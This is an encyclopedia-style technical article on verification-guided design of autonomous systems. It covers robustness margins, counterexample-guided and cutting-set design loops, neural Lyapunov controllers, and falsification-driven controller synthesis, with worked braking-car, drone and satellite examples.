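# Verification-guided design: using robustness test results to revise the design of autonomous systems

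## Design parameters, disturbances and the loop between design and testing

Verification-guided design is a way of developing autonomous systems, such as drones, driverless cars and automatic insulin pumps, in which engineers use the results of safety tests to revise a design and then test it again. Building such a system involves choosing its parameters, such as how strongly a controller corrects an error, where the sensors sit and what weights a neural network carries. It also involves looking for conditions in which the system fails. These are often separate jobs, and designers decide for themselves how to respond to the failures that testing finds. Dawson observed in *Breaking things so you don't have to*, a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, that existing verification methods give little guidance on how to make a design more robust to the failures they uncover. Verification-guided design is an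 attempt to supply that guidance by using each failure to help choose the next set of parameters.

The idea draws on several older fields. Control engineers have long analysed whether a feedback system stays stable under disturbance and which states it can reach. Robust optimization picks the decision whose worst outcome over a stated range of possibilities is the least bad. Program synthesis, where a computer writes a program to meet a specification, contributed a pattern in which one procedure proposes a program, another looks for an input on which it fails, and that input guides the next proposal. A Berkeley thesis, *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapts this pattern to autonomous systems with learned components and concludes that design and verification must each consider feedback from the other.

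Other branches of engineering have long had comparable tools. A mechanical engineer, for example, draws a part in one program and analyses its performance in another. But robot designers still rely heavily on experience and tedious hand-tuning of parameters, according to *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming* (Dawson and Fan, 2022).

### What the designer can set and what the designer cannot

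The *design parameters*, written θ, are the quantities that the designer can set. The *disturbances*, written φ, are quantities that affect the system but that the designer cannot set, such as wind, road friction, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers. A *simulator* takes one value of θ and one value of φ and computes a run, which is the sequence of states that the system passes through.

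Dawson and Fan give the example of a small ground vehicle that has to drive through a narrow doorway. It estimates its position from a heading sensor and its measured distances to two radio-like beacons. The six design parameters are the two floor-plan coordinates of each beacon and two gains of the steering controller. The disturbances are the vehicle's starting state and the errors in its motion and sensors, and these errors add six new numbers at every time step. A run of 100 steps therefore has more than 600 disturbance values and six design values. This imbalance is common, and it is one reason why looking for failures can be harder than adjusting the design.

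The simulator in this scheme is deterministic. All randomness comes from φ, so the same θ and φ always produce the same run. An engineer who finds a failure can therefore replay it exactly and check whether a changed design still fails under the same φ.

Engineers describe the disturbances either as a set of possible values, such as every wind force up to some maximum, or as a probability distribution. A set does not specify which values are likely, but it is enough to check whether any disturbance causes a failure. Estimating how often the system fails requires a distribution, and if the distribution is wrong, the estimate will be wrong even with a perfect simulator.

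The order of events matters too. The designer has to fix θ before the system goes into use, and only then do the disturbances arrive. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, treat this as a game in which the environment moves second and does as much harm as it can. If J(θ, φ) stands for a cost that is high when the system behaves badly, the designer's problem is

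min over θ of ( max over φ of J(θ, φ) ).

The goal is to choose the design whose worst case is best. (The paper prints the two operators in the opposite order, although in its text the designer commits first.) Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for most realistic systems, so the methods work in rounds.

### The requirement and its margin

A *requirement* is a condition that every run has to meet. Take a robot that must always stay at least 2 m from an obstacle. Suppose that a simulated run brings it to distances of 6.0, 3.5, 2.3 and 4.1 m at successive moments. The run meets the requirement, and its closest approach leaves 0.3 m to spare. That 0.3 m is the *robustness margin*, written ρ:

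ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2 m.

If the robot had come within 1.4 m, the margin would have been −0.6 m. A run meets the requirement if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Unlike a bare pass or fail, the margin also ranks the runs that pass. A run with 0.3 m to spare and a run with 3 m to spare both pass, but the area near the first is a better place to start looking for failures.

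Requirements are often more complicated than this, and engineers commonly write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each phrase has a rule for computing the margin. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, as above, and "eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to be met once. "And" takes the smaller of two margins. Suppose the same robot must also come within 1 m of a charging dock at some point. If its closest approach is 0.2 m, it meets that condition by 0.8 m, but the margin for the two conditions together is still 0.3 m, the smaller of the two.

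The measure goes back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). The paper compared two signals under the requirement that a value which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals met the requirement, but one did so barely, and adding a little noise made it fail. The paper defined the robustness of a passing signal as its distance from the nearest signal that fails. Its rules for operators such as "always" and "and" give a number that never exceeds this distance. So if a run has a margin of 0.3 m, any other run whose distance from the obstacle stays within 0.3 m of the first run's at every moment must also pass. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), to state how strongly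 a signal satisfies a formula.

The margin describes a single run, so a design with a wide margin in still air may have none in a crosswind. Dawson and Fan make this distinction, and they report that planning for a wide margin alone is often not enough to keep a plan from failing when the environment changes slightly. Margins can also be hard to compare. If a requirement joins a distance in metres to a speed in metres per second, taking the smaller of the two margins compares numbers in different units. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that variables of large magnitude can dominate the result. Rescaling helps, but only if the engineer knows each variable's range beforehand.

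The *cost* J turns all this into a number for an optimizer to reduce. In their planning paper Dawson and Fan use

J = −ρ + λ × (other costs),

where the other costs cover such things as fuel and λ is a small weight that keeps safety first. A run fails when its cost exceeds a threshold J*. If the cost is simply −ρ, the threshold is zero. Once fuel enters the sum, a safe but thirsty run can have a cost above zero, so it is better to judge failure by ρ itself. Readers who go on to the literature should watch the signs, since Corso and colleagues define cost the other way round and treat low values as the dangerous ones.

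### The loop

With these quantities in place the procedure has four steps.

1. Propose a design θ.
2. Search for disturbances φ under which this design fails. Each one is a *counterexample*.
3. Revise θ so that the system passes in those cases.
4. Test the revised design with a new search, and return to step 3 if it fails.

The new search is necessary because a revision can leave other failures in place and create new ones. The designer should also keep the earlier counterexamples, because a revision that addresses only the latest one may undo the previous repair.

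Dawson and Fan run the loop in this way to plan the motion of robots and spacecraft. Their algorithm starts with a small list of randomly drawn disturbances and finds the θ with the lowest average cost over the list. It then looks for the disturbance under which this θ performs worst, adds it to the list and optimizes again. Each added counterexample counts toward the average, but the new θ may still fail it. A θ that does very well on nine cases and fails the tenth can have a lower average cost than one that narrowly passes all ten.

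A proof that the current design meets its requirement under every disturbance in the stated set ends the loop. Without a proof, the stopping rule is partly a convention. Dawson and Fan stop when the search returns the same worst disturbance in two successive rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds. A repeated worst case shows that the procedure has settled, but the search moves in local steps and may have missed a worse disturbance. The rule also does not check whether the design meets its requirement under the repeated disturbance. Other testers measure how thoroughly their trials cover the space of disturbances, for example by the size of the largest region that contains no trial, and stop when the gaps are small enough.

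The loop can also end in defeat, when the counterexamples on the list are such that no permitted θ passes all of them.

### Three kinds of verifier

A *verifier* is any procedure that takes a design and reports on its failures. Verifiers differ in what they can report, which determines what the designer can do next.

Some verifiers try to prove that no failure exists. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the task as showing that the requirement holds for every starting state and every input signal in the model. A common method computes a region that contains every state the system can reach. If the region does not overlap the unsafe states, the design is safe as modelled. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the region usually also includes states the system cannot reach, and the overlap may contain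 only those. Such methods need the system's equations and scale poorly to larger systems. For some quite small classes of equations, including polynomial differential equations in three or more variables, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the requirement holds.

A *falsifier* searches for failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist. It can treat the system as a black box, feeding in disturbances and observing the resulting margin, so it works on large simulators and on neural networks that are too big to analyse. One common variant looks for the most likely failure, which helps designers avoid spending effort on very unlikely events. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. This matters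 more in a design loop than in a one-off test because the next revision will respond to whichever failure the falsifier found.

An estimator works out how often the design fails. The simplest version draws disturbances at random from the distribution expected in use, simulates each one and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Failures of a mature system are rare, so this can take many runs. If a design failed in 1% of runs or more, a tester would see 299 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean runs are fair evidence for a rate below 1%. For similar evidence of a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that also collects individual failures and identifies the most likely one while estimating the rate.

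| Kind of verifier | What it returns | What change of design it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | A proof of safety within the model, sometimes a counterexample, or no verdict | None needed after a proof; after a counterexample, a revision aimed at that case |
| Falsifier | One or more counterexamples with their margins, or nothing | A revision that makes the found cases pass |
| Estimator | A failure rate with its uncertainty, and usually a sample of failing runs | A revision that lowers the rate, even if no design removes every failure |

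*Algorithms for Validation*, a forthcoming textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, divides the same material in a similar way, with falsification and failure-rate estimation under sampling methods and proofs under formal methods. In practice the division is loose. When a prover fails to find a proof or a falsifier fails to find a counterexample, the engineer still doesn't know whether the system meets its specification.

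### A braking car

In an invented example of this loop, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes fully when an obstacle is θ metres ahead. The designer sets θ. The disturbances are the friction μ between tyre and road, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and the delay t before the brakes act, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6 s.

During the delay the car covers 20t metres. It then needs a further v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is the speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s this comes to 20.4/μ. The requirement is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle, so the margin in metres is

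ρ = θ − (20t + 20.4/μ).

The designer starts with θ = 35. On a dry road with quick brakes (μ = 0.9, t = 0.2), the car needs 26.7 m to stop and has more than 8 m to spare. The falsifier then finds a failure at μ = 0.6 and t = 0.4. The car travels 8 m during the delay and 34 m under braking, for a total of 42 m and a margin of −7 m. The designer then raises θ to 42.

This revision fixes the failure that was found and every other combination that needs no more than 42 m. However, at θ = 42 the margin in the found case is exactly zero, so the collision happens again if the road is slightly more slippery.

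A second search, on the revised design, finds a failure at μ = 0.4 and t = 0.6. Here the car needs 12 m for the delay and 51 m for braking, a total of 63 m, so the design falls short by 21 m. This shortfall is three times as large as that of the first failure, although the design has improved. The same conditions also caused a failure at θ = 35, with a shortfall of 28 m, but the first search stopped at a failure that was easier to find. How much the second failure matters in use depends on how often slippery roads and slow brakes occur together, which neither search measured.

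The designer could set θ to 63 m and search again. If the third search found nothing, that alone would not show that 63 m is enough.

If θ were set to 200 m, the car would pass every test in the range, but it would also brake hard for any object 200 m ahead, including objects that would have moved out of the way and false detections by the sensors. Traffic behind would have to react to these sudden stops. Even with θ at 63 m, the car with quick brakes on the dry road stops about 36 m short of the obstacle. The design problem therefore has to account for the drawbacks of braking early.

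Suppose the designer adds a small penalty on θ and minimizes J = −ρ + λθ. Each extra metre of θ raises the margin ρ by one metre but adds only λ to the penalty, so for any λ below 1 the optimizer will push θ to its upper limit. In this example it is better to require a margin of at least zero in every known case, and then choose the smallest θ that meets this requirement.

Some failures cannot be fixed by changing θ. If the car's sensor detects obstacles only within 60 m, the car cannot brake for them at 63 m, and testing will keep finding failures on slippery roads with slow brakes for any value of θ. Fixing them requires changing something other than θ, perhaps by lowering the speed, improving the sensor, or using a controller that estimates friction and adjusts its braking point to the road. Verification-guided design tunes an architecture that has already been chosen. Dawson and Fan call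 this a "deliberately narrow view" of engineering, and defend it by arguing that automatic tuning frees the designer to think about the architecture.

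## The loop with a verifier that can prove a design safe

If the verifier can prove that a design has no failures, the loop can end with a guarantee. The standard version of this loop, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), comes from computer science, where it was developed for writing programs. Lecture slides from the University of Washington trace it to a 2006 conference paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues. Just as CEGIS looks for one program that gives a correct output for every input, the loop for an autonomous system looks for one θ that meets the requirement for every φ in a stated set.

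The loop runs as in the previous section, but with a stricter rule for revising the design. Each new θ must pass every case stored so far, whereas the planner of Dawson and Fan only lowers the average cost over them. If no θ can pass them all, this proves that the architecture or the requirement must change.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a system in which a programmer leaves parts of a program blank and the computer fills them in. In the simplest example, the program multiplies x by a missing constant, and the result must equal x + x. Suppose the first test input is 0. Every constant passes, so the computer might pick 5. The verifier then returns x = 3, for which the program gives 15 instead of 6. Only the constant 2 passes this test, and the verifier finds no input for which it fails. The loop needed two test inputs, although even a simple program can have more than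 four billion possible inputs.

Solar-Lezama presents the idea that a few inputs are enough as an empirical hypothesis. The hypothesis held well for a program for the AES encryption cipher, where the system filled in more than 1,024 constants after analysing only 600 candidates. But one can construct programs for which the loop has to go through every input. The verifier also checks inputs only up to a size limit set by the user, so the proof does not cover larger ones.

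### When the loop ends

The loop must end if the number of possible designs is finite. Each counterexample rules out at least the design that failed on it, since that design would fail a stored case if it were chosen again. The loop must also end if the number of possible disturbances is finite. The current design passes every stored case, so each counterexample must be new, and eventually none are left.

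Neither argument applies when the parameters are real numbers, as gains and distances usually are. The braking car from the previous section needs to start braking about 63 m from the obstacle to be safe in all conditions. Suppose the designer starts with θ = 35 and always picks the smallest θ that passes the stored cases, while the verifier always returns a case in which the car needs a distance halfway between the current θ and 63. The designs are then 35, 49, 56, 59.5, 61.25 and so on. They never reach 63, so the loop never ends, even though every counterexample is genuine.

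If the designer can set θ only in whole metres and rounds up, the sequence is 35, 49, 56, 60, 62, 63, and the loop ends. It would also end, after a single repair, if the verifier returned the worst case. So whether the loop ends depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns as well as on whether they are correct.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study this dependence. They distinguish falsifiers from verifiers that return a counterexample whenever one exists, and ask which programs the loop can eventually find when there are infinitely many candidates. Having the verifier always return the smallest counterexample does not enlarge the range of programs that the loop can find, although small failing cases are easier to diagnose.

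Allowing only counterexamples below a fixed size narrows the range. Engineers often set such a limit to save time, for example by simulating only the first ten seconds of each run. The loop can then settle on a design that fails at thirty seconds.

Jha and Seshia also found that restricting the verifier's counterexamples sometimes helps. If the verifier may return only counterexamples smaller than some correct example that the loop has already received, a loop with limited memory for past cases can find some programs that it could not find from arbitrary counterexamples, although it misses others. With unlimited memory, this advantage disappears.

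These results don't show how long the loop takes. For a finite set of candidates, Jha and Seshia prove that finding the correct one with the fewest possible counterexamples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. When only one candidate is correct, the number of counterexamples also has a lower limit called the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of examples needed to single out the hardest candidate when the examples are chosen as helpfully as possible. For some sets, this limit is one less than the number of candidates. The loop then does no better than trying the candidates one by one, and the guarantee that it will end is of little practical use.

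### Designs that vary continuously

Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, give a version of the loop for real-valued designs. In the notation used here, their problem is

minimize c(θ), subject to f(θ, φ) ≤ 0 for every φ in the stated set.

Here c is whatever the designer wants to keep small, such as fuel or braking distance, and f is the amount by which a run violates its requirement, so f = −ρ. Each φ contributes one constraint, and the set usually contains infinitely many φ, too many to pass to an optimizer.

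The *cutting-set method* starts with only the expected value of φ and finds the optimal θ for it. It then computes the φ that violates the requirement most under this θ, adds the constraint for that φ and optimizes again. It stops when the largest violation is at most a small tolerance ε. Each new constraint cuts away a part of the design space that includes the current design, which gives the method its name.

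In each round the optimizer applies only some of the constraints, so the design it finds scores at least as well on the objective as the best design that is safe in all cases. If that design also passes the worst-case analysis, the method has proved that it is both safe and optimal among safe designs, up to the tolerance.

To show that the method ends, suppose that in round k the worst disturbance φₖ violates the requirement by more than ε under the design θₖ. All later designs must satisfy the constraint for φₖ, so moving from θₖ to any of them changes the violation under φₖ by more than ε. If the violation changes by at most G per unit of distance in θ, every later design must lie more than ε/G from θₖ.

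This applies to every pair of designs, so one could draw a ball of diameter ε/G around each of them without any two balls overlapping. Only a limited number of such balls fit into a bounded space. If the permitted designs lie within a ball of radius R in n dimensions, comparing the volumes shows that the number of rounds K satisfies

K ≤ (2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ.

(The paper prints RG instead of 2RG because its proof uses the diameter of the small balls where the volume formula calls for the radius.) With six design parameters and RG/ε = 100, the limit is about 66 trillion rounds. In practice the method takes far fewer, and Mutapcic and Boyd say about ten is typical.

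The argument assumes that the worst-case analysis is exact, which is possible for some problems. In the braking example, the car needs more distance when the delay is longer or the friction is lower, so the worst case is the longest delay on the most slippery road, and no search is necessary. Mehrotra and Papp (2013), in *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming*, later relaxed the assumption for a related method. Whenever some constraint fails by more than ε, their verifier only has to find a constraint that fails, which need not be the worst case.

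One of the examples in Mutapcic and Boyd is an array of 40 antennas. The designer gives each antenna a weight so that the array picks up signals from 60° and suppresses signals from outside 40° to 80°. Each antenna may sit up to 0.03 wavelengths from its planned position along either axis. If the antennas are exactly in their planned positions, the best weights hold the unwanted signals to 0.0026, on a scale where the wanted signal is at least 1. This performance is extremely sensitive to small shifts in position.

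After 20 rounds, the cutting-set method produced weights that hold the unwanted signals to 0.212 in the worst case. The worst-case computation was accurate to within 0.76%. When all the antennas are in their planned positions, these weights give 0.205, which is about 80 times worse than the original weights. If the installers could guarantee the positions, the original weights would be the better choice.

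Exact analysis is often unavailable, so the designer has to search for the worst case instead. A search can underestimate the largest violation, so the method may stop too early and return an unsafe design. Mutapcic and Boyd suggest putting the most effort into the check that decides whether to stop.

They did something similar in another example, in which a force has to bring two masses on springs to a target state. Six constants, which describe the masses, stiffnesses and damping, are uncertain. In each round they tested only the 64 combinations of the constants' extreme values. After six rounds, the largest deviation from the target had fallen from 0.68 to 0.15. They then tested 100,000 random combinations and ran local searches, and found no larger deviation. They think the extreme combinations very likely include the worst case, but do not claim to have proved it.

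### Controllers trained together with a proof of stability

Researchers have also used the loop to train controllers that provably bring a system back to a target state. The usual proof relies on a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. V falls along every trajectory, much as a pendulum's energy falls because of friction. Suppose that V falls at every state where it is below a certain level, and that all these states lie inside the region under study. A trajectory that starts among them cannot leave, because V would have to rise, and so it ends at the target. These states are therefore a proven part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the system reaches the target.

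The design parameters θ now include the weights of a neural network that computes V, as well as the controller's parameters. V is needed only for the proof, not to run the finished machine. A counterexample is a state at which V does not decrease.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) is an early demonstration. Training adjusts the controller and V to reduce the average violation of the conditions over a sample of states. A solver called dReal then searches for a violating state anywhere in the region except a tiny ball around the target, where numerical errors would interfere. If dReal reports that no such state exists, that report is always correct. A state that it does report may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions, but such a false alarm is harmless because it only adds a point to the training data.

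For an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright, the method found a V that is valid at every state within a distance of 6 from the target. An older method based on polynomials gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. These figures are not quite comparable, because the proved region of attraction is only the largest level set of V that fits inside that distance. Training took 25.5 units of time and the solver took 0.6, though the paper does not specify the unit. For a two-link robot with four state variables, these times rose to 6,000 and 458, and V was valid only within a distance of 0.5.

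To avoid numerical problems in the solver, Chang and colleagues slightly loosened the conditions for the two-link robot and for a hovering aircraft with six state variables. Their proofs for these two systems therefore establish slightly less than the original conditions require. They also note that the controllers were almost always linear in practice, so the neural network contributed mainly to the proof. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) states that later researchers reported errors and difficulties in reproducing the method's results on systems with more than two dimensions.

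Yang and colleagues changed the condition the verifier checks. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box chosen in advance, and then took the largest level set inside it. The new condition requires V to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only where V is below the chosen level. They illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional system that moves a tenth of the way to its target at each step. Every state in a square around the target converges, but the earlier methods can prove this only for the largest disc inside the square, which covers 79% of its area.

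The change matters more in larger systems. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, training under the old condition never settled, because the search could always find another violation. The old condition can hold only if the controller stabilizes every state in the box, which may be impossible for any controller when the box is large and six-dimensional.

Yang and colleagues also took the slow verifier out of the loop. During training they look for violations with a quick gradient search, which can't prove that there are none. After training they run α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output over a whole box of inputs. If the bounds are tight enough, they show whether the box contains a violation. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones, where the bounds are usually tighter, and tries again. It repeats this at different levels of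 V to find the largest region it can verify. If a proof fails, the researchers get a smaller region instead of a new training case.

The table gives the verification times that Yang and colleagues report for their own controllers. When a controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings, the dimensions include the estimation errors.

| System | Readings available to the controller | Dimensions | Verification time |
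|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

For the pendulum and the vehicle with full state readings, the proved region contains the regions from all the earlier methods in the comparison. The pendulum with angle readings was a harder test than those in earlier studies because its motor could exert at most a third of gravity's maximum torque. Earlier studies had allowed more than eight times gravity's maximum torque, which is enough to push the rod upright from any position.

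More recent work keeps the same verifier but works towards the proof during training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines training with the box-splitting that α,β-CROWN uses. The verifier now also has a tutorial for control engineers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

### What the proofs cover and what they cost

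A proof of this kind applies only to the model and to the disturbances the designer has listed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, only the starting state is uncertain. The proof for the drone therefore assumes still air, exact lidar readings and a drone that moves just as the equations predict. A gust of wind could push the real drone out of the proved region. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024), which also trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, leaves model errors and tests on real systems to future work.

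One response is to list more disturbances. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) searches for counterexamples among combinations of the system's state and physical parameters, so a single training run has to handle a range of parameter values. This brings the method closer to real conditions, but each parameter adds a dimension to the space a verifier would have to cover.

A proof of stability shows that the system stays in the proved region, but the designer still has to check that this region contains no obstacles or other dangerous states.

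The proof also depends on the verifier working correctly. Yang and colleagues found that the published verification code for a 2023 method had certified a region for a six-dimensional aircraft model without checking all of it. With the code corrected, the verification failed.

The other limit is computation time. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals produces 100 boxes in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. α,β-CROWN avoids checking many of these boxes by splitting only where its bounds are too loose, and it scales better than earlier tools. It checked the same regions of the same six-dimensional aircraft model in 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 seconds for the 2023 method. Its verification times for the controllers in the table still rise from half a minute in two dimensions to almost nine hours in eight.

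The same proof covers a run of ten steps or ten million, because the Lyapunov condition compares each state only with the next one. The computation required grows with the number of quantities that matter at a single step. Yang and colleagues describe the dimensions of their systems as moderate, and leave controllers that work from images or point clouds to future research. A single camera image contains thousands of numbers, so designers of such systems usually have to rely on falsifiers instead.

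## The loop with a verifier that only searches for failures

Designers who don't require a proof can apply the loop to much larger systems, including those that steer by camera. But a falsifier may return a different failure each time, and if each revision addresses only the latest failure, the loop may never converge.

### A game in which the designer moves first

The design problem from the first section is min over θ of max over φ of J(θ, φ). Dawson and Fan print it as max over φ of min over θ, and the two orders can give very different answers.

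In this invented example, a drone has to fly straight through a gap in a crosswind. The designer sets a fixed sideways tilt θ before take-off. The wind φ ranges from −1 (full strength from the left) to 1 (full strength from the right). The cost is J = (θ − φ)², which is zero when the tilt cancels the wind.

In the printed order, the wind comes first and the designer responds with θ = φ, so the worst-case cost is zero. This would be correct for a drone that measures the wind before it chooses its tilt. If the designer has to commit first, the most harmful wind is whichever extreme is farther from θ, and the best choice is θ = 0, with a worst-case cost of 1. The printed order can never give a higher value than the correct one, so it can make a design problem look easier than it is. Papers that use the margin instead of the cost may correctly write max over θ of min over φ of ρ, because the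 designer wants a high margin, but θ still belongs on the outside.

The simplest way to play this game is to alternate between finding the best θ for the current φ and finding the worst φ for that θ. Dawson and Fan note that such methods may never converge. If they do, they end at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

The drone example has no such pair. Starting from θ = 0.2, the worst wind is −1, at a cost of 1.44. The best tilt for that wind is θ = −1, but then the worst wind is 1, at a cost of 4. The next tilt is θ = 1, for which the worst wind is −1 and the cost is 4 again. The procedure then alternates between these two tilts forever. Each fits one wind perfectly but has a higher worst-case cost than the starting design.

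Keeping a list of past counterexamples reduces the swinging. With both winds on the list, the average cost is θ² + 1, which is lowest at θ = 0, the best design. The next search may return −1 again, which moves the minimum to θ = −1/3 and raises the worst-case cost to 1.78. Adding a wind of 1 then brings θ back to 0. These swings shrink as the list grows because each new case has less weight in the average.

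### The planner of Dawson and Fan

The planner combines such a list with *domain randomization*, which optimizes a design for its average cost over randomly drawn disturbances. Each round finds the θ with the lowest average cost over the list, then adds the φ that is worst for that θ, until the same φ comes up twice in a row. In the experiments, the list started with eight random disturbances. The limit was ten rounds, but the planner always stopped sooner.

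The random cases keep the first designs from fitting a single disturbance. The counterexamples then add cases that a random draw would probably miss. The planner follows gradients in both searches, changing θ to lower the average cost and φ to raise the cost. Either search can get stuck at a local optimum.

To compute these gradients, Dawson and Fan wrote their simulator in JAX, a software library that works out the derivatives of a program automatically. The margin needs a further change. The margin for "always" depends only on the worst moment of the run, and when a different moment becomes the worst, the gradient jumps. The planner therefore replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth versions:

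smooth max(x₁, x₂, …) = (1/k) log(e^(kx₁) + e^(kx₂) + …)

smooth min(x₁, x₂, …) = −smooth max(−x₁, −x₂, …)

The robot in the first section exceeded its required distance by 4.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 2.1 m at four successive moments, so its exact margin is the smallest of these, 0.3 m. The smooth minimum is 0.300 m with k = 10, but −0.1 m with k = 1, so a passing run looks like a failure.

However, a small k lets the optimizer improve several close approaches at once. With k = 1, the third moment gets 67% of the weight in the gradient and the second gets 20%, whereas with k = 10 the third gets practically all of it.

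For n values, the smooth minimum can be too low, and the smooth maximum too high, by at most log(n)/k, or 4.6/k for a run of 100 time steps. "Eventually" uses the maximum, so a run that narrowly misses its goal can have a positive smooth margin, and so it is safer to recompute the final margin with the exact minimum and maximum.

Because the gradient passes through the whole simulation, the planner can jointly adjust the planned path and the gains of the controller that follows it. Dawson and Fan knew of no earlier temporal logic planner that also used gradients with respect to the disturbances.

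### Two satellite missions

Dawson and Fan tested the planner on a simulated 500 kg satellite that has to meet another satellite in orbit. In the first mission, it must come within 0.1 m of the target, but must stay at least 2 m away until it has slowed to 0.1 m/s. In the second, it must also spend at least 10 seconds between 2 and 3 m from the target. The design parameters are the points of the planned path and the controller's gains. The only disturbances are the satellite's starting position and velocity (six numbers), so the experiment does not cover errors in thrust or sensing during the flight.

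They ran each method 50 times per mission with different random seeds, and computed the margin of each finished plan under its worst disturbance.

| Method | Failures, mission 1 | Failures, mission 2 | Average planning time, mission 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases plus counterexamples | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 53.7 s |
| 64 random cases | 14 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 114.3 s |

In the second mission, the planner took 194.2 seconds on average, and optimization over 64 random cases took more than twice as long. A failure here means the planner produced a plan that violates the requirement from at least one permitted starting state, so three failures in 50 do not mean that a plan fails on 6% of flights.

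The planner added a median of two counterexamples per mission, so a typical list had ten cases, and it gave better plans than 64 random ones. This is plausible if the worst starting states lie near the corners of the permitted range, because a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of falling within the tenth of the range nearest a given corner on all six axes.

The planner also did better than an older method that can use counterexamples. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published in 2015, translates the requirement into linear constraints, some of them on whole-number variables. Such problems allow stronger guarantees, but the time to solve them can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. Dawson and Fan could not solve any of these problems to optimality within an hour, so the older method never reached its first counterexample. They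 instead used its best plan after a fixed time. It had found a valid plan after 500 seconds in 34 of 50 trials of the first mission, and after 1,000 seconds in only 16 trials of the second.

The failure counts depend on how well the final test found the worst disturbances. The only search for them that Dawson and Fan describe is the gradient search inside the loop. If they used that search again, some plans that passed may fail under disturbances it cannot find. The comparison may also favour their planner, because its plans had been revised using this search and the plans built from random cases had not. Testing with a different falsifier, or with a large random sample like the one Mutapcic and Boyd used, would be fairer. As future work, Dawson and Fan propose combining the planner with falsification tools such as Breach and with model checking that can prove a plan safe.

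They also planned a version of the second mission, without the speed limit, for a small wheeled robot. Planning took 26 seconds, and in the demonstration the real robot met the requirement with a margin of 0.0255.

### Controllers that tolerate a faulty camera

Gradients are hard to obtain when the simulator draws a street scene and perception software interprets the picture. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator and perception software as a black box. They leave the perception software unchanged and look for a controller that works despite its errors.

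The method first replaces the perception software with a simple *surrogate model*, which gives a range of possible readings for each true state of the car. The surrogate initially assumes that every reading is exact. A program finds a controller that works with the surrogate, and a falsifier then tests this controller in the full simulator. Each failing run shows where the car really was and what the camera software reported. The method sorts these data into clusters and fits an upper and a lower bound to the readings in each cluster. The next controller must be safe for every reading between the bounds.

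In the first experiment a car has to stay within 1 m of the lane centre and be nearly centred and straight within four seconds. It measures its heading accurately but estimates its distance from the centre by camera. The steering command is

p₁ × (heading error) + p₂ × (estimated distance from the centre).

The first controller had p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8, and the falsifier found failures. Using data from 11 failing runs, the method changed the parameters to p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and the falsifier found no more failures. The new controller relies much more on the heading, which is the reliable measurement. The failures that led to this change had not occurred in uniformly random simulations.

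In the second experiment, a car has to brake for cones on the road. As in the first section, braking too early endangers the traffic behind, so Ghosh and colleagues put a second car behind the first and required the first to stop without hitting the cones or being hit from behind. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones. The controller relies on this estimate only when it is below p₁, and otherwise slows the car to p₂ metres per second.

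The first design had p₁ = 25 and p₂ = 7.02. It failed when the network reported cones closer than 25 m that were much farther away. The car braked hard and the one behind ran into it. After one revision, only a few failures were left, all in scenes where a broken-down car was nearly the same colour as the cones. The final design used 40 counterexamples in total and had p₁ = 16.5 and p₂ = 7.6. It ignores the network's estimates until they put the cones closer than 16.5 m.

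The surrogate assumes zero error wherever the failing runs provided no data. The controller is therefore prepared only for perception errors like those the falsifier has already found. Ghosh and colleagues declare success when the falsifier finds nothing within a fixed number of attempts.

### Repairing rules and code

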